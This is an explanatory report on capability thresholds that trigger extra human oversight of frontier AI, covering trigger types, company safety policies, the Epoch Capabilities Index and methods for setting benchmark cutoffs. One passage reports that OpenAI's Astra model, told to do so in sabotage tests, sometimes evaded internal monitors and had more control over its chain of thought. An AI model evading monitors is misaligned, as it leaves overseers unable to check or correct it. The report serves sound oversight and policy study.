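# Capability thresholds that trigger heightened human oversight of advanced AI systems

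## What a capability threshold is and what it triggers

A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability, fixed in advance, that triggers extra review or safeguards. AI companies set such thresholds in their safety policies, and governments have begun to ask for them in law. Fixing the level early lets people decide what would worry them before anyone has a finished product to defend.

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model named Astra and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. After more tests, the company reported on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen and test the protections around the model.

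Some of the evidence on Astra came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One of them, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. A threshold concerns an ability, such as breaking into well-defended systems without help, and a cutoff is the score at which the threshold counts as crossed. Because scores can misjudge ability, testers may declare a crossing for a model that lacks the ability (a false alarm), or a model that has the ability may score below the cutoff (a miss).

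ExploitBench could have given OpenAI a false alarm, because Astra's training data might have included the flaws and their solutions. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Lowering a cutoff would reduce misses, but it would also cause more false alarms.

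### Four kinds of trigger

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three possible triggers for a review: training compute, capability and risk. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, and capability is a rough proxy for risk. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, described a fourth trigger based on outcomes, meaning whether a model could enable a harmful scenario specified in advance.

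| Trigger | Quantity measured | Earliest point at which it can be known | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations spent on training | Before training, as an estimate | Loose |
| Capability | Performance on tests | During training, sometimes only after release | Closer, but blind to who uses the model and how |
| Estimated risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | After testing, once someone has modeled the misuse | Direct in principle, unreliable in practice |
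| Outcome | Contribution to a specified harmful scenario | After testing against that scenario | Close for that scenario only |

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons for using such thresholds: there are fairly authoritative ways to count compute, developers can estimate the figure before building anything, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to confirm it. The last advantage is still mostly potential because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking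 what developers report.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. The same paper estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold in roughly twenty months, so a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers many more. Developers can also reach frontier ability without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four routes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers rather than during training. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compute threshold can exclude small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only benign ones.

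Capability is more closely tied to harm because the danger comes largely from what the model can do. A model that helps chemists find medicines might also help someone find toxins. But the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes another weakness, which is that people often learn of a capability only after a system has finished training or even after its release. By then the model exists and someone could steal it.

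A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. Other industries have long used such limits, and Koessler and colleagues collected examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI has no comparable record of incidents to support figures like these. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. And a company that estimates its own risk benefits from a low estimate.

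Some people still want to define the trigger by harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft proposal from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a threshold is easy to understand, but someone still has to forecast whether a model would exceed it.

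Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes, one of which is the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Meta lists what those people would have to do, such as consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols, and then assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. Presumably, a model that adds nothing to what other tools already offer would not meet the threshold. Scenarios should stay relevant longer than test questions, but a threat that nobody wrote down triggers nothing. In practice, outcome thresholds differ little from capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Meta among the companies that have capability thresholds.

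### Compute as a filter, capability as the trigger

Koessler and colleagues recommend using three of these measures together, each for a different purpose. Compute comes first because a developer can forecast it. It is an easy way to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and it can justify early precautions such as tighter security, but it is too crude to determine whether a model may be released. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler add that a developer should be able to drop compute-based precautions if they turn out to be unnecessary.

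The results of capability tests determine whether a company must add safeguards before it proceeds. Koessler and colleagues prefer these tests to risk estimates for this purpose because test results are much less uncertain.

A company can set a capability threshold by working backwards from the level of risk it will accept. Suppose it will accept at most a 0.01 percentage-point rise in the chance that a terrorist group acquires a biological weapon. It maps the steps from model to weapon and works out how much biological skill a model would need before its release added more risk than that. That level of skill becomes the threshold. This method measures risks from different domains in a common unit. Without one, a company may set its cyber threshold at a far more dangerous level than its biological one and never notice. Companies that consider only whether harm is possible, and not how likely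 it is, can also set thresholds that are too strict.

If risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release, they are also a shaky basis for the capability threshold that does decide it, and errors are harder to see once they are built into the threshold. Koessler and colleagues reply that risk estimates should inform the threshold, along with expert judgment and safe-design principles such as redundancy, but not determine it. This seems right, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever weighs these inputs. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate party to decide how much risk is acceptable.

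A separate problem with the filter is that a model below the compute threshold may never reach the capability test. *The California Report* and *Beyond Training* still accept compute as an early screen, but both note that the shift toward computation at answering time weakens it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead proposes auditing general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, likewise argues for a capability-based definition that changes as the field advances. Either approach would catch a small but capable model, but nobody can apply it until there is a model to test, a delay that compute thresholds avoid. Using compute and capability criteria together would cover more than either alone.

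### The forms a threshold takes

Most capability thresholds are descriptions in words. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. That definition includes no score, so the perfect result on ExploitBench could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI also relied on expert-led trials, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. Microsoft defends verbal thresholds, arguing that they stay flexible while risk assessment methods are still new. However, two careful readers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a verbal threshold.

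A threshold set as a score on a single test leaves less to argue about. The March 2025 edition of METR's survey names xAI and Magic as the two companies that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. But such thresholds can become outdated quickly. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI reported that its models went from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag challenges, a standard kind of hacking exercise, between August and November 2025. They would have passed a 50% cutoff within those three months, and nobody could have told from the score alone whether the newer model could do serious damage.

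A composite score combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so it depends less on any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, is a composite score for general ability, and a cutoff on it would not be specific to hacking or biology. The one-year rule in *Frontier AI Auditing* is similar, except that its cutoff rises whenever the best models improve.

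A threshold can also be a rate of change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes one that concerns a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Testing a single model cannot show that this threshold has been crossed, because measuring the speed of progress requires comparing a series of models.

### From 2023 to the present

METR introduced the idea of company policies built on thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a policy that rated risk from "low" to "critical" and allowed the release only of models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised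 to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had listed twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds.

In 2025, models began to approach the capability thresholds in their developers' policies. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning" line for cyberattacks, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of protections. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) objected that Google alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether its model had crossed it and decided how to respond. They pointed out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products.

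Governments have moved some way in that direction since Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, when regulators did not yet use capability thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, and a California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that creates a classified benchmark for cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), but the scheme is voluntary. Outsiders cannot yet judge the details because the administration finalized its testing framework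 in August without releasing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while working toward an answer. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The cybersecurity threshold does not measure these abilities. How capable a model is and whether people can still check its work are separate questions, and capability tests address only the first. The second concerns checkability, which is how reliably a given reviewer, with given time and tools, can tell correct AI outputs from faulty ones. Checkability depends on the reviewer as well as the model, so no capability score can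 determine it.

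## How many benchmarks are combined into one score

The simplest kind of composite score is a weighted average, in which someone decides how much each test counts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together, from the same set of results. The choice of method helps determine which models exceed a capability threshold.

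### Weighted averages

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. It combines nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the score, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Tests and their share of the total |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
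| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AA-Briefcase, which consists of tasks from long office projects, counts three times as much as AutomationBench-AA, although it has 91 tasks and AutomationBench-AA has 657. The way results are scaled also affects how much a test counts, but this is harder to see. Briefcase results are Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by whom they beat. Artificial Analysis converts a rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the gap between two models in the middle of the range, which would have the same effect as doubling the test's weight.

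Mistral Large 4, for example, scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, according to Raschka's online gallery of model designs. The average of these scores is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The two can diverge because Artificial Analysis freezes the Elo rating used in the total while the published rating keeps changing. If knowledge work counted for half and the other categories shared the rest equally, the model would score 30.9. If science counted for half, it would score 21.7. Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score in November 2026, at 65. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54 per task.

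Different weights can also reverse a ranking. Epoch AI has results for two OpenAI models from April 2025, o3 and o4-mini, both at a high effort setting. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, o3 scored 84% and o4-mini 82%. On FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, o3 scored 10% and o4-mini 17%. With equal weights, o4-mini has the higher combined score, 49.5 to 47. If the mock AIME counts for more than about 78% of the total, o3 ranks higher. At 90%, for example, o3 scores 76.6 and o4-mini 75.5.

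A company that used equal weights and a cutoff of 48 would therefore review o4-mini and let o3 through. With the 90% weighting and a cutoff of 76, it would do the opposite. The right weights depend on what the score is for, so no one can determine them from the results alone. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses different weights for different professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives Briefcase 30% of the finance and accounting index, twice its share of the general index.

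A weighted average also requires a score for every model on every test, or a rule for filling the gaps. This becomes a problem whenever the tests change. On November 2, 2026, shortly after the release of a new version of the Intelligence Index, 87 models in Raschka's gallery had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total under the new version. Raschka stores the old scores separately because a difference between versions may come from the tests rather than the models. For the same reason, a cutoff written for one version doesn't carry over to the next.

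### The formula behind the ECI

The ECI can compare models that have never taken the same test. The method comes from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from a formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

expected score = σ(*a*<sub>b</sub> × (*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))

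Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose a model has *C* = 2 and two benchmarks each have *a* = 1.5. On the benchmark of difficulty 1, the number inside the function is 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.5, and the model's expected score is about 82%. On the benchmark of difficulty 3, the number is 1.5 × (2 − 3) = −1.5, and the expected score is about 18%.

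The steepness of the curve depends on how much a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a gentler curve and can be used to distinguish models over a wider range of capability.

Ho and colleagues chose the S shape because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability, except where a test is far too easy or far too hard. The shape is only an approximation, because random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

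### Fitting an incomplete table

The formula closely resembles those of item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together. If two students each answer 15 of 20 questions correctly on different exams, their marks alone don't show who is better. But if other students have answered questions from both exams, their answers show which exam was harder, so the two students can be compared.

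The same logic works with AI models. Suppose every benchmark has a steepness of 1. Model P takes only Test 1 and scores 73%, so its capability is one unit above the test's difficulty. Model Q scores 88% on Test 1, which puts it two units above that test's difficulty, and 50% on Test 2, so its capability equals the difficulty of Test 2. Model R takes only Test 2 and scores 73%, so it is one unit above Q. R must then be two units more capable than P, although they took no test in common.

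Ho and colleagues had real data on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible results, or about a fifth. From these they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark. No set of values reproduces every result exactly, so a computer looks for the set with the smallest total squared error. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts them all together. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates. The process takes a few seconds. The researchers left out models with three or fewer results because those models have too few links to the rest of the table. Epoch AI likewise requires at least four results for an ECI score.

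The ECI uses each model's overall score on a benchmark, whereas item response theory proper uses answers to individual questions. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, enters the calculation as a single percentage per model. Ho and colleagues made this choice because many benchmarks have no public question-level results, and leaving those out would have shortened the record. An awkward consequence is that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, even though no model had answered any question differently.

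Nobody sets the ECI's weights by hand, but they still depend on which benchmarks exist and which of them Epoch AI includes. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

### Zero, unit and anchors

The fitted capabilities and difficulties have no natural zero or unit. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to them all would leave every expected score unchanged. Doubling them all while halving every steepness would also leave the scores unchanged. The 82% in the earlier example came from *C* = 2, *D* = 1 and *a* = 1.5. The values 12, 11 and 1.5 give the same result, and so do 4, 2 and 0.75.

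Researchers therefore have to set the scale by fixing two points, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. In their paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (at high effort) has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models were 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit there equals roughly 24 ECI points.

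Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a capability gain of a given size always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. For example, at a steepness of 1.5, a gain of half a unit roughly doubles the odds. Usefulness and danger don't necessarily grow in equal steps, though, so the index can't show how much more dangerous a model at a cutoff of 160 would be than one at a cutoff of 150.

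The scores also change after publication. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others, and it may revisit the anchors too. The shifts are usually small, but the ECI of Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in July 2025, rose from 134.9 in Epoch AI's 2025 data to 140.6 in the September 2026 data. Anyone who writes an ECI cutoff into a rule would need to specify which edition of the index applies.

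### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. The table below uses the formula to show why this happens. It gives the same model's expected score on five benchmarks with a steepness of 1.5, after its capability rises from *C* = 2 to 2.5.

| Difficulty of benchmark | Score at *C* = 2 | Score at *C* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
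| −2 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 82% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 68% |
| 3 | 18% | 32% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The improvement raises the score by 18 percentage points on the benchmark whose difficulty matches the model's ability, but by only about a tenth of a point on the easiest benchmark, where a few badly worded questions could hide it.

This is a problem when estimating capability from a score. Suppose the model scores 99% on the easiest benchmark instead of the expected 99.8%, perhaps because the answer key contains a few errors. On its own, that score would imply a capability of about 1.1 rather than 2. An error of the same size on the benchmark of difficulty 2 would change the estimate by only about 0.02. A perfect score is even less informative, because the formula reaches 100% only at infinite capability. A result like Astra's 100% on ExploitBench can set a minimum for a model's ability but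 can't show how far the model exceeds it.

Tests that are much too hard cause a similar problem to tests that are much too easy. For its field-specific indexes of ability, Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks on which a model scores between 5% and 95%, because results outside that range are too noisy.

Models now saturate benchmarks quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath in August 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that, less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers and 88% on the fourth and hardest, where Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026.

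Combining many benchmarks helps because a new, harder test can take over when an old one stops being useful. But the difficulty of the newest tests is the hardest to estimate. Almost every model does badly on them at first, and scores from the flat bottom of the curve give little information about where its middle lies. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. A leading model may therefore have near-perfect scores on the older benchmarks and informative scores only on a few whose difficulty is uncertain.

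This shows up in the margins of error, which Epoch AI estimates by drawing random samples from its results, refitting the index each time and reporting the range that covers the middle 90% of the estimates. In its September 2026 data, the range is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Part of that difference is probably because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at exactly 150, which leaves the scores of models close to it less room to vary.

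Some old, weak models have even less certain scores than the leading models. LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023 with a score of 96, has a range of 17.8 points. Old, weak models also sit on the flat parts of many curves, but at the bottom. A threshold for advanced AI has to work at the upper end of the scale, where uncertainty has been growing again.

### Current scores

In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, breaking the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The score has no maximum and isn't comparable to the Intelligence Index, where the same Claude model has 65.

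Epoch AI found in September that the highest ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among earlier models and later ones without this ability, the highest score rose by only 6 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024 and puts it at 90%. Anthropic tracks the speed of progress with an internal version of the ECI, and that speed matters for its safety policy.

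The five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 equals about four months of progress at the trend rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that interval, a level the line would reach around April 2027. One such model isn't strong evidence of a new trend, though a second or third would be harder to dismiss.

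### What a score predicts

An ECI score means little by itself, but the formula converts it back into an expected result on any benchmark in the index. The actual results below, from Epoch AI's 2025 data on three mathematics tests, give a sense of the scale. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. A dash means the data contain no result.

| Model | ECI in 2025 data | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 |
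|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 112.0 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini (high effort) | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3 (high effort) | 144.3 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

A model with a combined score of around 112 solves about half of the grade-school problems. At 126, it solves nearly all of them but almost none of the competition problems. Those become manageable between roughly 130 and 145, and models start to solve FrontierMath problems only above that range. None of these tests would be much use for measuring a model at 174.

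Individual models can score far from the expected result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, and a model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 both had an ECI of about 136, but the Claude model scored 22% on the mock AIME and the DeepSeek model scored 51%. Ho and colleagues checked how well their formula reproduces scores on each benchmark. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation between models for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40.

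The errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score implied, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different skills. A single number can't represent such differences, and highly specialized models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

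Epoch AI partly addresses this with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which use the same scale as the general index. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity index also includes tests that are not in the general one. A dangerous ability may rise faster or slower than the general score.

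The ECI tracks at least one measure from outside the index fairly well. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. When Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of the time horizon, capability accounted for 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon at the ECI's launch. If that relation still held, the step from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 would correspond to about one doubling, but the relation was estimated from much weaker models.

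Performance in an ordinary job is harder to infer from the scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly tied at the top of the ECI. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### A score built from human abilities

The ECI measures whatever the available benchmarks have in common. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead starts from a list of what a mind should be able to do. The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. Its ten parts include mathematics, reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each contributes up to 10% of the total, and 100% stands for the abilities of a well-educated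 adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

This is also a weighted average, with equal weights that were not derived from data. Its advantage over the ECI is that its scores can be interpreted without comparing them to other models' scores. It also reveals weaknesses in areas that few benchmarks cover. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, a weakness that would barely affect an index made mostly of short, self-contained tests.

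One drawback of using a score based on an educated adult's abilities to trigger extra review is that it caps the credit for each ability at 10%. A model that is far better than an educated adult at mathematics gets no more credit for it than one that merely matches the standard. Some of the abilities that worry companies most, such as breaking into hardened computer systems without help, are well beyond what an educated adult can do. The ECI has no such cap, as long as someone keeps writing tests that the best models fail.

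## How a cutoff is chosen

A composite score ranks models, but someone still has to decide how high a score warrants concern. There are at least five ways to choose that cutoff.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working back from harm | An accepted level of risk and a model of how harm would occur | The ability at which the risk becomes too high | Most of the numbers are guesses |
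| Expert judgment | Test questions and a panel's estimates | A pass mark | Panels disagree |
| Reference model | Scores of an older model that people consider safe | A score below which extra review is unnecessary | Gives no information about where danger begins |
| Human performance | Scores of people on the same tasks | A score relative to experts or novices | Tests cover only part of what experts do |
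| Moving line | Scores and dates of the best models | A line that rises with the field | Follows progress rather than danger |

### Working back from harm

Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a cutoff by working backwards from an accepted level of risk. This requires a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI system's abilities to the harm. They consider a complete risk model extremely difficult to build for a general-purpose technology, so they suggest starting with a few key scenarios.

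In an invented example, 200 groups a year try to shut down a hospital's computers and 1% succeed, which makes two successful attacks a year. A company decides that its next model may add at most one more a year, for a limit of three. Experts estimate the attackers' success rate with models at five rising levels of ability: 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.3%, 1.8% and 3.0%. There would be 2.6 successful attacks a year at the third level, which is within the limit, and 3.6 at the fourth, so the cutoff belongs between those two levels.

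If 400 groups were trying, the third level would already add 1.2 attacks a year, and the cutoff would have to drop by one level. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that the same capability can be manageable in one context and intolerable in another, depending on the available defenses and the current threats. A cutoff derived this way therefore needs revision when defenses or threats change, even if the models stay the same.

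*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for estimating the success rates. Each expert estimates every uncertain quantity in the risk model at five levels of capability, each represented by a benchmark task, and gives a best guess and a range. The experts then discuss the results and estimate again, and only the second set of estimates is used. A risk model with 20 such quantities would require 100 estimates per expert in each round.

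Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed out that experts rarely know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur, and that formal procedures for collecting their risk estimates are slow and expensive. Language models could provide estimates instead, and in some studies their estimates correlate highly with those of people. However, researchers validated one such method, AutoElicit, on structured tasks such as clinical classification, and questions about AI risk may be much more ambiguous.

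Companies already use a looser version of the method. OpenAI, for example, writes a threat model for each category of risk it tracks and sets capability thresholds to match. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI only 20% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. It notes that OpenAI implies its limits by describing scenarios, such as a new biological threat that could kill millions. Without an explicit limit, OpenAI has no definite level of risk from which to derive its thresholds.

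### Pass marks set by a panel

Experts can also set the cutoff score directly. They have done this for decades in educational testing, where the Angoff and bookmark methods are especially common.

In the Angoff method, each panelist imagines a test taker who barely deserves to pass and estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of these chances is the panelist's pass mark. On a test of five questions, for example, estimates of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% add up to a pass mark of 2.9. The cutoff is the average of the panelists' pass marks.

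The National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017) describes a modified version of this method, used in 1992 for the NAEP, a national test of American schoolchildren. Panelists made their estimates in three rounds, and between rounds they compared them with everyone else's and discussed the differences. Panelists usually also learn what share of students would pass. The method is laborious because a test with 100 questions and three cutoffs requires 300 judgments from each panelist in every round.

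The bookmark method requires fewer judgments. The organizers print the questions in order of difficulty, easiest first, with one on each page. Each panelist places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline test taker would have less than a 67% chance of answering correctly. The organizers then use item response theory to calculate the cutoff, which is the ability at which a test taker has exactly a 67% chance of correctly answering the last question before the bookmark. As *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) explains, the cutoff is not simply the number of questions before the bookmark.

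The ECI would allow a rough version of this for AI. Panelists could put benchmarks in order of difficulty and mark the first one on which a barely dangerous model would score below 67%. In the ECI's formula, a model scores 67% when

*C* = *D* + 0.708 / *a*

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* its steepness. At a steepness of 1, the cutoff would be 0.708 units above the difficulty of the last benchmark before the bookmark, or about 17 ECI points. With a 50% criterion instead of 67%, it would be exactly at that benchmark's difficulty. In theory, panelists would move their bookmarks to make up for the change, but Cizek and colleagues count it as an open question how well people can apply such criteria.

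The panel would also have only a few dozen benchmarks to sort, because the ECI uses each model's average score on each benchmark. Using question-level results, which Ho and colleagues consider a promising next step, would give panelists a much finer scale.

Nobody seems to have published an Angoff or bookmark exercise for an AI benchmark. The closest equivalent is probably the workshop in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), where experts turned scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, into probabilities for a model of cyber risk. The experts estimated the likelihood of success at each score but did not set a pass mark.

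One obstacle is that nobody has seen a model known to be only just dangerous, whereas teachers have met many borderline students. AI models also have different strengths from people, so a panelist who knows which questions a weak student would miss may have little idea which ones a weak model would miss.

### How far panels disagree

Panelists disagree a lot even when the students are familiar. Scores on the 1992 NAEP mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 40 points among students in the same grade. After three rounds of discussion, the panelists' proposed cutoffs still had a standard deviation of between 12.7 and 18.5 points. With a standard deviation of 14 points, the middle two-thirds of the cutoffs spanned 28 points, roughly the gap between a student at the 25th percentile and one at the 50th.

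Averaging removes some of this variation. The organizers split the panelists into two groups, which followed the same procedure with different halves of the questions. The two groups' cutoffs were less than 4 points apart for the "Basic" level in fourth-grade mathematics, but more than 17 points apart for the "Advanced" level in fourth-grade reading.

The type of question also mattered. When the panelists judged multiple-choice questions in fourth-grade mathematics, they set the Basic cutoff at 190.8, which 80% of students would have reached. On short-answer questions they set it at 218.3, which only 52% would have reached. When the National Academies reviewed such differences in 2017, researchers still had no definitive explanation for them. AI benchmarks vary even more in format, from multiple-choice questions to projects that take hours.

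Medical schools have had similar trouble setting pass marks. MacDougall (2015), in *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices across UK undergraduate medicine*, describes a study in which five British schools used the Angoff method on the same clinical exam. Their pass marks differed so much that the same performance could have passed at one school and failed at another. *Standard setting* compares two methods on one group of 78 students. Everyone passed under a modified Angoff method, but only 85% passed when the cutoff was one standard deviation below the class average. According to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, most of the literature finds that different methods produce different pass marks.

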